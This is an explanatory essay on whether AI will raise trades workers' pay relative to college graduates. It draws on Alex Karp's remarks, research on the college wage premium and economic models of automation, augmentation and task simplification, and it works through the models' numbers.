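# Will AI shift economic power from high-skill to trades workers, and what could taxing its proceeds do?

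## What is being claimed, and how would we know if it were true?

For most of the past half-century, American employers have paid college graduates much more than workers without degrees. Economists have attributed a good part of that gap to technology that raised the demand for educated workers. AI systems that draft, code and analyse could have the opposite effect. If they make cognitive skill cheap, electricians, plumbers and other trades workers, who do skilled manual work that requires them to be on site and usually learn it through an apprenticeship, might end up in a stronger position.

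Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies, expressed that view on the business channel CNBC on 12 March 2026. He said that AI "disrupts humanities-trained, largely Democratic voters, and makes their economic power less", while it increases the economic power of "vocationally trained, working-class, often male voters". In the same interview, quoted at more length in Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Insists He Doesn’t Support Regime Change Wars*, he spoke of disrupting the "economic and, therefore, political power" of one party's base. *Palantir CEO says AI ‘will destroy’ humanities jobs* (Munis, 2026) reports that Karp had said in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, that AI "will destroy humanities jobs" and that there would be "more than enough jobs" for people with vocational training.

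The reaction was mostly hostile, though even a scathing column, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech says the quiet part out loud*, granted that Karp was predicting more than endorsing. Alex Stephany, whose company Beam sells AI tools to public services, disagreed, arguing in Fortune twelve days after the interview that Karp was making a choice "and calling it destiny". Stephany accepted that AI will reshape economic power but not that the outcome is fixed, since companies and governments decide where to use the technology and could direct it to health care, human services and infrastructure, which are short of staff. That is a fair point about what executives build, but it doesn't settle whether AI will shift economic power to trades workers, because executives don't set the market wage for plumbers. Neither Karp's quoted remarks nor Stephany's column contains any wage data.

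### Relative pay, real pay and power

No statistical agency publishes a measure of "economic power", so checking Karp's claim means choosing something measurable in its place. One option is relative pay, or whether trades workers earn more compared with graduates than before. Another is real pay, or whether a trades worker's wage buys more than it used to. The third is power in the ordinary sense, which could mean more bargaining power with employers, a larger share of national income relative to the owners of capital, or more political influence.

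Trades workers' pay can rise relative to that of high-skill workers while falling in real terms. Suppose an electrician earns $70,000 and an analyst $100,000, and that some years later, after adjusting for inflation, the electrician earns $68,000 and the analyst $85,000. The electrician's pay has risen from 70% to 80% of the analyst's, even though it has fallen by $2,000 a year.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, followed US weekly earnings from 1961 to 2023. College graduates' real earnings began to fall around 2000 and rose again only in the recovery from the 2007–2009 recession. The real earnings of workers with just a high school diploma had barely changed since the 1980s, and men's had mostly drifted down. High school graduates therefore gained a little relative ground in the 2000s,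 though their own real earnings did not rise. After the pandemic, they gained relative ground because their wage growth sped up while college graduates' wage growth did not slow, according to Bengali, Sander and colleagues (2023) in *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity*.

Bargaining power is harder to observe. Union membership is one rough measure, and it has fallen in the trades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's labour-data agency, put the share of construction workers in a union at 17.5% in 2000. JD Supra's *Union Membership Rate in U.S. Held Steady in 2025* puts it at 11.1% in 2025. The rate across all industries fell less over the same period, from 13.4% to 10.0%. Membership doesn't capture all bargaining power, since an electrician in a town short of electricians can get a better deal by threatening to leave.

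Power also depends on what everyone else gains, and Karp's other public remarks are in tension with the CNBC claim. In Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025), published that November, he asked whether the vocationally trained worker on the factory floor would share in the prosperity at all, and warned of dysfunction and even violence if the benefits did not spread. By July 2026 he was more pessimistic. *Palantir boss warns AI may worsen income inequality* (Kitson, 2026) reported that he expected AI could take his own fortune from $15 billion to almost $300 billion, while the average middle-class salary would at most double over ten years. Karp called this a "complete decoupling". Doubling in a decade means growth of about 7% a year, which is a large raise, but relative to a fortune that grows nearly twentyfold, the salary would shrink to about a tenth of its former size. An electrician could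 therefore come to earn more than a paralegal and still have less economic power than before.

### The college wage premium

Most of the relevant research measures relative pay through the college wage premium, the gap between graduates' and non-graduates' average wages. Economists usually state the premium in log points, meaning the natural logarithm of the wage ratio. A premium of 0.575 means a wage ratio of e^0.575, or about 1.78, so graduates earn about 78% more. Logs are convenient because equal steps represent equal proportional changes, but readers can mistake them for percentages. When the premium goes from 0.626 to 0.575, the wage ratio falls by about 5%, while the percentage gap falls from 87% to 78%.

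The size of the college wage premium depends on which groups are compared. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao compare people whose schooling stopped at a college degree with people whose schooling stopped at a high school diploma, and find a raw gap of about 75% in 2023. The Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* compares everyone who has at least a bachelor's degree with everyone who does not, and finds a gap of about 90% in 2022. Neither figure is wrong, but combining a year from one series with a later year from the other would give a misleading trend.

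Within any one data series, the history of the college wage premium is fairly clear. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) shows that the premium narrowed between 1914 and 1950, rebounded in the 1950s and 1960s, and narrowed again in the 1970s. *What happened to the college wage premium?* (McKay, 2025) puts the wage gap between college and high school graduates at 39% in 1980, 79% in 2000 and slightly below the 2000 level in 2023. The long rise therefore ended about two decades before generative AI reached offices. Some researchers report a recent fall, from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026 in the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), but that fall started from a plateau.

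The Current Population Survey, the source of many of these figures, can also mislead. To protect privacy, the Census Bureau does not release the exact pay of the highest earners. Until April 2023 it recorded them all at a fixed cap, and since then it has recorded a mean that it recalculates every month. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) warns that this change alone raised the recorded pay of top earners, which can inflate the measured premium in AI-exposed occupations in the same years that AI arrived. A researcher who ignores the change is therefore more likely to miss a fall in the premium than to find one that did not happen.

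### Supply, demand and the premium

The standard explanation treats the premium as the result of a race. Education adds graduates to the workforce, which pushes their relative wage down, and technology adds demand for them, which pushes it up. Autor and colleagues derive this formula from a model in which firms combine two kinds of labour and pay each what its last hour adds to output:

ln(w_S / w_U) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(L_S / L_U)]

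The left side is the premium in log points, where w_S is the wage of graduates and w_U is the wage of high school workers. L_S / L_U is relative supply, the amount of graduate labour for each unit of high school labour. (Autor and colleagues split workers with some college evenly between the two groups.) D is relative demand, which rises when technology makes graduates more useful to employers relative to everyone else. σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily employers can swap one group for the other. The easier the swap, the less wages move when supply or demand changes.

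In an economy with equal amounts of the two kinds of labour, ln(L_S / L_U) is zero. If σ is 1.62, the estimate of Autor and colleagues, and D is 0.93, the premium is 0.93 / 1.62, or about 0.574, and graduates earn 78% more. If relative demand for graduates then drops by 0.1, perhaps because software has taken over some of their work, the premium falls to 0.83 / 1.62, or about 0.512, and graduates earn 67% more. If instead D stays at 0.93 and relative supply grows by 10%, ln(L_S / L_U) rises to about 0.095 and the premium falls almost as far, to 0.515. This matches the rule of thumb Autor and colleagues report, that 10% more relative supply cuts the premium by around 6%.

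The results are nearly identical, so wages alone cannot show whether a premium fell because employers wanted fewer graduates or because universities produced more of them. Economists have to infer D from wages, head counts and an assumed σ, so a measured "fall in demand" is whatever remains after they have accounted for supply. AI could have contributed to that remainder, but so could anything else that changed in the same years.

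The result depends heavily on the assumed σ, and economists disagree about its value. Autor and colleagues place most estimates between 1 and 2.5, while the Cleveland Fed prefers 5. If graduates went from one-third of the workforce to two-thirds, a fourfold increase in relative supply, their wages would fall relative to those of other workers by 24% with a σ of 5 and by 60% with a σ of 1.5. The argument for the higher number is that graduates have multiplied since the 1960s and their premium has grown anyway. With a low σ, this would require their relative efficiency to have risen 48-fold, and output should then have reached about six times its actual level, unless non-graduates had meanwhile become drastically less productive. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao propose a middle position, that the two groups became easier to substitute for one another over time. With a high σ, a given drop in D would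 reduce the premium less. In the example above, the drop of 0.1 would take the gap only from 78% to 74%.

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, attribute the slowdown in demand for skilled workers before AI to the age of technologies. New technologies need skilled people to run them and become easier to use as they mature. The flow of new technologies quickened in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. Their model of that pattern yields a 32% rise in the skill premium that begins to reverse in the 2010s. If they are right, some decline in the premium was already on its way when generative AI appeared.

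Institutions and bargaining power can also change relative pay, even without a change in technology. Autor and colleagues found that their formula fits relative pay over the century well but misses its falls in the 1940s and the late 1970s, which they attribute largely to unions, government wage pressure and a higher minimum wage.

### Non-graduates and trades workers

The premium sorts people by schooling, whereas Karp's claim is about kinds of work, and the two groupings overlap badly. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers 155.5 million jobs in May 2025, construction and extraction account for 6.4 million, or 4.1%. Electricians hold 757,220 jobs and plumbers and pipefitters 465,840, together less than 1% of the total. (The survey leaves out the self-employed, and so misses tradespeople who run their own businesses. It also files heating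 technicians and welders under other headings.)

The typical worker without a degree does not work in a skilled trade. Home health and personal care aides hold 4.3 million jobs, and retail salespersons and fast-food workers hold 3.9 million each. The aides alone outnumber plumbers, electricians, carpenters, heating specialists, welders, car mechanics, roofers and power-line installers combined, according to the education news site Chalkbeat, and their median pay is about $35,000 a year. Most of the better-paid manual trades are overwhelmingly male, while women do much of the care work, so Karp's phrase "often male" fits electricians better than it fits workers without degrees as a whole.

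We can learn little about the trades from the premium, as some rough arithmetic shows. McKay puts the share of the labour force aged 25 and over with a degree at 45%. If people without degrees therefore hold roughly 85 million of those 155.5 million jobs, construction and extraction workers make up about 7.5% of that group. A 10% raise for all of them would lift average non-graduate pay by about 1% and reduce the premium by about 0.01. The same raise for shop assistants, fast-food workers and care aides, of whom there are nearly twice as many, could narrow the premium even if electricians got nothing.

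Both groups also include cognitive and physical work. The 1.4 million elementary school teachers need a degree, but they also need to be in the room. Office and administrative support, which software can plausibly do, employs 17.8 million people at an average of $51,560, and most of those jobs don't require a degree. If AI makes cognitive work cheaper, it could hurt far more non-graduates in offices than there are trades workers to benefit.

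A fair test of Karp's claim has to compare pay by occupation. In May 2025 electricians earned $71,490 on average, a little above the $69,770 average for all jobs and about 75% of the average in business and financial occupations ($95,230). If Karp is right about relative pay, that percentage should rise. For electricians to be better off, their pay also has to rise faster than prices.

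## How could AI lower the pay of cognitive skill?

Well-paid cognitive work is the most exposed to AI. Morgan Stanley grouped occupations by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up (reported in Fortune, 2026). Median pay was $97,000 in high-exposure occupations and $46,000 in low-exposure ones. Nearly 70% of workers in high-exposure jobs had a bachelor's degree, compared with about 10% in low-exposure jobs. A high score can go with rising or falling pay, though. A lawyer who now drafts contracts in half the time and a translator whose clients have switched to software both have highly exposed jobs.

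Economists therefore treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other doctors, manages staff and documents findings. AI can do one of these tasks itself (automation), make the radiologist faster at it (augmentation) or lower the skill it requires (simplification).

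### Automation, augmentation and simplification

Suppose software starts writing the reports on normal chest X-rays by itself. This automation moves the radiologist's time to the job's other tasks. Pay could rise or fall, because the hospital needs fewer radiologist hours for each scan, but each hour now goes to work the software cannot do. If software took over nearly all the tasks, the hospital would have little left to pay a radiologist for.

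With augmentation, the radiologist still reads the scan but works faster, perhaps because software sharpens the image. If all radiologists speed up by the same proportion, the best of them stay as far ahead of the average as before. Whether radiologists earn more depends on how many extra scans hospitals want once each reading costs less.

When AI simplifies a task, more people can do it. If software finds and explains a fracture on a scan, a general doctor or a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can treat patients) might handle readings that used to need a specialist. Specialists would then face more competition, even though they are as skilled as before.

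Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, express this in a formula. They score skills and task requirements on a scale from 1 to 7. For each skill in which a worker falls short of a task's requirement, they multiply the worker's output by exp(−0.044 × gap²). Take a task that requires a verbal skill of 5, a specialist who has 5 and a nurse practitioner who has 3. The gap of two points costs the nurse practitioner 16% of output. If AI makes both of them 25% more productive, the nurse practitioner still produces 84% as much as the specialist. If AI instead lowers the requirement to 4, the gap shrinks to one point and costs only 4%. The nurse practitioner's output rises by 14%, the specialist's stays the same, and the ratio between them goes from 84% to 96%. (The model also gives more skilled workers a general advantage in every task, which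 this example leaves out.)

Radiology offers an early test of these ideas. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton urged the field to stop training radiologists, predicting that AI would replace them within five years. According to Althoff and Reichardt, the number of radiologists instead grew by 23.2% between 2016 and 2024, compared with 9.8% for all occupations, while their wages grew by 30.1%, compared with 36.9%. Simplification would produce this pattern of more jobs and slower pay growth. But the evidence matches the model only loosely, because the model's forecast covers all practitioners who diagnose and treat patients, not just radiologists, and hospitals may have hired more radiologists for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population.

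### How far pay gaps could narrow

Althoff and Reichardt give each worker five skills (manual, math, social, technical and verbal) instead of sorting workers by schooling. They used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 to estimate how these skills affect pay. This US survey tested the aptitudes of people from one generation and then followed their jobs and wages. The estimates use data from age 25 up to 2022. Workers in the model choose among 93 groups of occupations. They learn by doing tasks somewhat beyond their ability, and changing occupation costs them the equivalent of 29% of a year's pay.

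To estimate AI's effects for the model, Althoff and Reichardt asked several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to rate how AI would change each of 19,530 work tasks if progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the ratings for moderate progress, AI saves workers 25% of their time on average and can complete 22% of tasks by itself. The most common change in required skill is a drop of one step out of seven.

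The main result is a fall in the 90-10 wage ratio, which divides pay at the 90th percentile of the wage distribution by pay at the 10th. The ratio falls by 24% in the moderate scenario (for example, from 5 to 3.8), 13% with slow progress and 33% with rapid progress. Average wages rise by 28% in the moderate scenario. The gains are largest at the bottom and almost zero at the 99th percentile, so the pay of the highest-paid workers falls only relative to everyone else's.

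In Althoff and Reichardt's model, augmentation raises average wages by 22% and automation by 8%. Simplification lowers them by 3%, because people who do easier tasks learn less at work, but it accounts for all of the fall in inequality. When they removed simplification from the model, inequality rose slightly.

These figures assume that everyone uses AI and that firms lose nothing by adopting it. In a second version, firms lose some of a worker's output to training and reorganisation when they adopt AI for that worker. Althoff and Reichardt estimate this loss from 2024 survey data on who used AI at work, and it ranges from 22% for the fastest learners to 28% for the slowest. With these losses, the 90-10 ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%, so some people, presumably those near the top, must earn less than before. They regard this version as conservative, since the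 losses should shrink as the technology matures.

In the model, verbal skill loses the most value, and manual and math skills lose the least. The AI raters predicted that writing, judgment and critical thinking would become much easier, and that equipment maintenance, repair and installation would change least. Among college majors, engineering, mechanics, architecture and physics gain relative to the others, while law, philosophy, political science and sociology lose. This gives some support to Karp's prediction about humanities graduates, but the effect is small. Talented writers still end up much better off than they would without AI, because one more point of verbal skill lowers a new worker's lifetime gain from AI by 0.8%, while the average gain is worth a permanent pay rise of 37%.

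The reliability of this result depends mostly on the ratings, because the narrowing comes entirely from the AI raters' opinion that AI will lower skill requirements. Althoff and Reichardt checked that opinion against US job advertisements. Before 2022, specialised vocabulary showed no unusual trend in advertisements for the occupations that the raters expected AI to simplify most. It then became rarer, and by early 2026 it had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations. This is good evidence that skill requirements have fallen where the ratings predicted, though white-collar hiring also changed in other ways after 2022.

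The model also has no unemployment and counts only wages, so it leaves out people who lose work during the transition and the income of those who own AI. In Stanford's *Lower-skilled workers could earn more in an AI world*, Althoff says the research highlights "the more optimistic case". According to the article, lower-skilled workers stand to earn at least 15 to 45% more over a lifetime, but in the paper that range is the gain in overall welfare for current workers at all skill levels, expressed as an equivalent pay rise.

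### Why growing occupations can pay less

In Althoff and Reichardt's results, an occupation's wages and employment often move in opposite directions, whereas most accounts of automation have them rise or fall together with employers' demand. Architecture and engineering, along with the sciences, gain the most employment and have the largest declines in average wages. When AI makes a job easier, more people qualify for it, and the extra competition holds pay down. The newcomers are also less skilled than existing workers, so the occupation's average wage falls even if nobody takes a pay cut. But AI can do all 12 of telemarketers' tasks, so their employment collapses, while their relative pay hardly changes because the work has not become easier for newcomers.

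Something similar happened when offices and warehouses got computers. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, whose routine tasks computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost the easy part of their job, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept reconciling accounts and solving problems, which fewer people could do. Their hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the hard part, such as tracking stock and working out prices, and kept counting and shelving. Their hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million. They had earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but earned about a third less by 2018.

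Autor and Thompson call the hard tasks in a job expert and the easy ones inexpert. They assume that a person who can do a difficult task can also do any easier one, but not the reverse, and that each worker has to do all the tasks in the job. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter. Automating an expert task makes entry easier and lowers pay, while automating an inexpert task makes entry harder and raises pay.

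Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations. To measure expertise without relying on opinions of what is difficult, they looked in official task descriptions for rare words that belong mainly to one field, such as terms from masonry or engineering, and treated them as signs of expertise. They then compared the tasks listed for each occupation in 1977 and 2018. Where required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall. They acknowledge that software may instead have made the accounting clerks so productive that firms needed fewer of them.

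A task can be expert for one person and inexpert for another, so the same software can raise some people's pay and lower others' within a single profession. In Autor and Thompson's example of programming, AI takes over routine code and leaves senior engineers with design and architecture, which should raise their pay. Writing working code was the expert task for junior engineers, so their pay should fall while more people enter the field. Autor and Thompson expect similar pressure on doctors if AI learns to diagnose and licensing rules let nurse practitioners take over some of the work. They predict that medical associations will try to prevent this. Licensing can keep a profession's pay up for some time after its work has become easier.

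Early evidence from the AI period fits this account. A study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, described in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), found that advertised wages rose slightly more in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) links generative AI to lower pay for people with a master's degree or higher, and attributes this to easier entry and crowding.

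Average pay in an occupation can also hide what happens to the people in it. *How much of your job will AI take over?* (McKay, 2026) describes a model by the economists Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann in which AI fully automates the processing and analysis of records, a large part of a financial analyst's work. Average wages in such occupations rise because workers have more time for communication and negotiation, even though skill at handling records has lost its value. Analysts who were best at handling records and poor with clients move to other jobs and earn less. The people who gain most are good with clients and were previously kept out by their weakness at records.

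### The case for rising returns to top skill

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a much less equal outcome by treating AI as something that people have to build. They divide workers into three groups. The first does tasks that AI can also do, such as routine coding, legal clerking and translation. The second, which includes machine-learning engineers and system architects, helps build AI and is also useful to other industries. The third, which includes doctors, teachers and nurses, uses AI but neither builds it nor competes with it.

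As AI improves, it gets cheaper. An employer can buy AI instead of hiring a routine coder, so the coder's wage falls with the price of AI, in both absolute and relative terms. Engineers' wages grow faster than GDP because AI companies and other industries compete to hire them, while doctors' and teachers' wages grow in line with GDP. In Jackson and Kanik's illustration, the three groups are equally large and equally important in producing ordinary goods, so each begins with a third of all income. If building AI takes coders and engineers in equal measure, their formulas give engineers half of all income, coders a sixth, and doctors and teachers still a third by the time AI has fully replaced coders in ordinary production. After that, all three groups' wages grow in line with GDP, but the new gaps remain.

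In Jackson and Kanik's model, retraining coders as engineers doesn't narrow the wage gap between the two groups during this transition. In the standard model of the college wage premium, by contrast, more graduates mean a lower premium. More engineers put downward pressure on engineers' wages in Jackson and Kanik's model too, but they also make AI cheaper to build, which lowers the wages of the remaining coders, so the ratio between the two wages stays the same. Coders who retrain still earn more, so retraining is worthwhile for them.

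In this model, pay rises for a particular kind of high skill, and many cognitive workers lose out. Korinek and Suh describe a scenario with the same pattern in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). As automation advances towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any human cognitive task, a shrinking group of superstar workers earns ever more, while most people's labour loses much of its value.

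Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, uses a model to predict that the price of ordinary cognitive skill will dip as AI takes over routine work, then recover because people still need such skill for tasks that only they can do. In the model, the wage for skill that comes from first-hand experience with other people, such as a teacher's ability to notice that a student has stopped listening, rises and may overtake the wage for ordinary cognitive skill. Wong's example is IKEA, whose chatbot came to resolve about 47% of customer inquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants.

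Wong argues that experience of dealing with people is protected because it leaves no record for AI to train on, however much computing power is available. This is hard to reconcile with Althoff and Reichardt's results, in which majors that rely on social skill are among the losers. If recordings of conversations and lessons capture enough of this experience, the protection disappears.

Data linking AI to higher returns for top earners are still limited. *Augmented Human Capital* (Espinal Maya, 2026) combined a 2024 household survey of 105,517 workers in Colombia with a language model's scores of how much AI could help in each occupation. Pay was higher where occupations that AI could help coincided with high estimated AI adoption, and this premium was 19 times as large at the 90th percentile of wages as at the 10th (coefficients of 0.269 and 0.014). This is weak evidence that AI favours high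 earners, because the survey had no question about AI use. Espinal Maya instead estimated adoption from the share of workers in formal jobs, average education, average income and the share of large firms. A measure based partly on income will tend to rise with pay whether or not anyone uses AI. The data also cover a single year, so they can't separate an effect of AI from a pattern that existed before it, and some coefficients in the text differ from those in the tables.

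### What the disagreement turns on

The models seem to disagree partly because they compare different people. Althoff and Reichardt's 90-10 ratio covers the whole workforce, while Jackson and Kanik's widest gap is between the builders of AI and the workers it replaces. A few thousand engineers could come to earn far more than everyone else while the typical graduate's pay falls relative to the typical non-graduate's.

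Which workers gain from AI depends partly on whether it advises people or works by itself. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares the two cases. AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it solves problems they would otherwise pass to an expert, and it may compete with the experts who used to give that advice. AI that works autonomously is better for the most knowledgeable workers, because it can do the routine work and leave them the hard cases. Chatbots that answer questions resemble the first kind and agents that carry out whole assignments resemble the second, so results from chatbots may be a poor guide to what agents will do.

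The result also depends on how good AI is compared with the workers who use it. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies that measured who gained from AI within a single job. The gap between stronger and weaker workers narrowed in seven of them, including studies of coding, consulting, legal work and customer support. It widened in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. In the paper's model, the effect can reverse as AI improves, even in the same job.

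An example with invented numbers shows how AI could lower the pay of cognitive skill. A job consists of drafting and judgment. The weaker worker scores 2 at drafting and 6 at judgment, and the stronger one scores 6 and 12. AI can only draft, and workers use it only when it drafts better than they do. Output is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so a low score on either task keeps output low. Benzell and Myers's formula gives a harmonic mean when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and Althoff and Reichardt use almost the same value, 0.49.

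| AI's drafting score | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Weaker as a share of stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| 60 | 10.9 | 20 | 55% |

At first, AI helps only the weaker worker, and the gap closes quickly. Once AI drafts better than both workers, judgment limits what each can produce, and the stronger worker has twice as much of it. An early experiment would therefore show AI reducing inequality, while one that compared a good tool with a better one would show AI increasing it. If AI also became better than both workers at judgment, they would produce the same amount and neither would earn more for skill. This pattern depends on the stronger worker being better at both tasks. If they were better at judgment but worse at drafting, they would benefit first from AI that drafts, and the gap would widen from the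 start.

Jackson and Kanik's result also depends on the assumption that building AI requires scarce people whom AI cannot replace. In their equations, if such people had no part in building AI, all wages would follow GDP and relative pay would not change. The workers who gain in their model therefore keep that advantage only as long as AI cannot do the work of the engineers who build it.

Finally, a tool can narrow pay gaps only if lower-skill workers use it. Imas notes in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that less experienced workers tend to benefit more in controlled studies, which direct everyone to use AI and usually train them. Outside such studies, use is concentrated among higher-skilled, higher-income workers. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, similarly reports that 52% of bachelor's degree holders say AI makes them more productive, compared with 31% of people with only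 a high school diploma. It also cites a survey of 81,000 users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in which the lowest- and highest-paid workers reported the largest gains. Low-wage users often said AI let them take on tasks they couldn't do before. But these users had already chosen to use AI, so their answers are weak evidence about workers who have not.

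## Would cheaper cognitive work raise the pay of trades workers?

AI could raise electricians' pay without changing anything about their work. A new apartment block needs drawings, permits and cost estimates as well as wiring. If software makes the paperwork cheaper, developers can afford to put up more blocks, and electricians still have to wire each one. Economists call two inputs complements when neither can easily replace the other. When one becomes abundant, the other becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. How much of that gain electricians would keep depends on how many other people take up physical work and whether customers can still afford it.

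### A worked example

Suppose an economy's output is again a harmonic mean, 2PI/(P + I), where P is physical output and I is cognitive output. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. If employers pay for each kind of work what its last unit adds to the total, they pay 2I²/(P + I)² for a unit of physical output and 2P²/(P + I)² for a unit of cognitive output.

When physical output (P) and cognitive output (I) are both 1, the economy produces 1 and a unit of each earns 0.50. If AI doubles I, the economy produces 1.33, a unit of physical output earns 0.89 and a unit of cognitive output earns 0.22. Pay is in goods, so physical workers can buy 78% more than before.

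A cognitive worker's pay depends on where the extra output comes from. If AI helps each worker produce two units instead of one, the worker earns 0.44, or 11% less than before. If AI produces the second unit by itself, the worker earns 0.22 and the owner of the AI collects the other 0.22. In that case, many cognitive workers would have good reason to look for physical work.

As cognitive workers move into physical work, the gain in pay shrinks. If AI makes up for the cognitive work they leave behind, I stays at 2. A unit of physical output then earns 0.65 when P is 1.5 and falls back to 0.50 when P reaches 2, because pay in this formula depends only on the ratio of I to P.

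If the elasticity were 2 instead of 0.5, buyers would switch more readily to the cheaper cognitive output, and doubling I would raise physical workers' pay by only 21%. Their share of all income would fall from 50% to 41%, rather than rise to 67% as it does with an elasticity of 0.5.

The most important thing missing from the example is equipment. Physical workers need vans, cranes and workshops, and the supply of these doesn't grow when an accountant loses a job. In Penn Today, Marinescu, an economist whose model is discussed below, compared the problem to having more and more drivers for the same number of cars. The table adds equipment to the example by treating physical output itself as a harmonic mean of workers and machines, with one unit of each at the start. Physical workers' starting pay is set at 100.

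| | Pay if physical work needs no machines | Pay with a fixed stock of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 |
| AI doubles cognitive output | 178 | 178 |
| The physical workforce also grows by half | 131 | 100 |
| The physical workforce doubles instead | 100 | 64 |

With a fixed stock of machines, half as many newcomers are enough to wipe out the gain, and doubling the workforce leaves physical workers much poorer than before AI. Investment can prevent this. If the stock of machines also doubles, pay is 151 when the workforce has grown by half and 100 when it has doubled.

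### Kording and Marinescu's model

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), by the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania, gives a fuller version of this argument. It divides production into a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, which covers tasks that people could do remotely. Surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching count as physical because someone has to be there. Between 30% of American workers (those who have to use their feet or legs) and 44% (those in manual occupations) belong to the physical sector, so trades workers are a small part of it. On the lower figure, doubling the physical workforce would mean moving more than two in five of all other workers into it.

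Each sector combines labour with its own kind of capital. AI replaces workers easily in cognitive tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.2, while machinery replaces them less easily in physical tasks, with an elasticity of 0.6. The outputs of the two sectors are complements, also with an elasticity of 0.6. Workers move freely between sectors until both pay the same.

Kording and Marinescu treat AI and machinery differently because their prices behave differently. They say the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months. US businesses' capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it in about 20 years. Firms therefore automate cognitive tasks long before physical ones, and the workers they replace move towards the physical sector.

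AI then affects wages in two opposing ways. The scale effect pushes wages up, because AI produces more cognitive output, which makes physical work more valuable. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, give the example of AI that improves a restaurant's marketing and food purchasing, so that kitchen and dining room staff get more done. The reallocation effect pushes wages down, because more workers share the same amount of machinery.

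In the baseline version, the wage is proportional to (total output / the physical sector's share of workers)^(1/0.6), so it rises as long as output grows by a larger percentage than that share does. If automation raises output by 20% and the physical sector's share of workers grows from 30% to 33%, the wage rises by 16%. If the share instead grows to 45%, the wage falls by 31%.

Kording and Marinescu simulate AI taking over a growing share of cognitive tasks while the stocks of AI and machinery stay fixed. Wages rise and then fall. Under their equations, wages peak at about a third above their level in an economy without automation, when AI does roughly a quarter of cognitive tasks. When AI does all of them and everyone works in the physical sector, wages are about a fifth below their peak but still slightly higher than at the start.

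That path is an illustration, and Kording writes in *Intelligence saturation* that it "isn't a prediction". He and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to make wages rise and then fall. One is the physical sector's weight in total output, which they set at 0.20. At 0.35, wages rise all the way to full automation. The elasticity between the two sectors matters just as much. At 0.5, wages end up higher than without automation, and at 0.9 they end up far lower. Nobody has measured this elasticity. Kording and Marinescu took their value of 0.6 from estimates of how easily American manufacturers swap machines for workers, reasoning that machines resemble the physical sector and workers the cognitive one. They also find that doubling the stock of machinery makes wages climb faster and reach a higher peak, so they suggest subsidising investment in industries such as construction and hospitality.

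### What changes when AI keeps growing

In the baseline, the economy has a large but fixed amount of AI. When AI automates a new task, the person who used to do it has to find other work. But adding more AI to the tasks it already does raises output without taking over anyone's task, which makes workers in both sectors more valuable.

In a second set of simulations, Kording and Marinescu assume that AI takes over all cognitive tasks within five years while the amount of AI keeps growing. If the amount doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in those five years, and wages rise throughout the transition. They level off afterwards because the fixed supply of physical labour and machinery limits output. If the amount doubles every two years, it grows less than sixfold over the same period, and wages rise more slowly but don't fall.

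Wages do fall in the third simulation, which combines the slower growth of AI with an elasticity of substitution of 1.33 between the sectors. At that value, virtual products can replace physical goods and in-person services fairly easily, as when a customer service bot replaces a call-centre worker. Wages drop before automation is complete because the sector that displaced workers are moving into is also losing customers to AI. After that, wages grow again, and easy substitution means they can keep growing without limit as long as AI keeps expanding.

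In the model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in cognitive jobs is falling. (The magazine version of the argument has "rises" by mistake.) A falling share is therefore a warning sign, and it is easier to observe than an elasticity. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2025 study by Hampole and colleagues in which less exposed occupations, such as food preparation, lost employment share because firms that didn't use AI grew more slowly. If that were still the pattern, automation should be raising wages.

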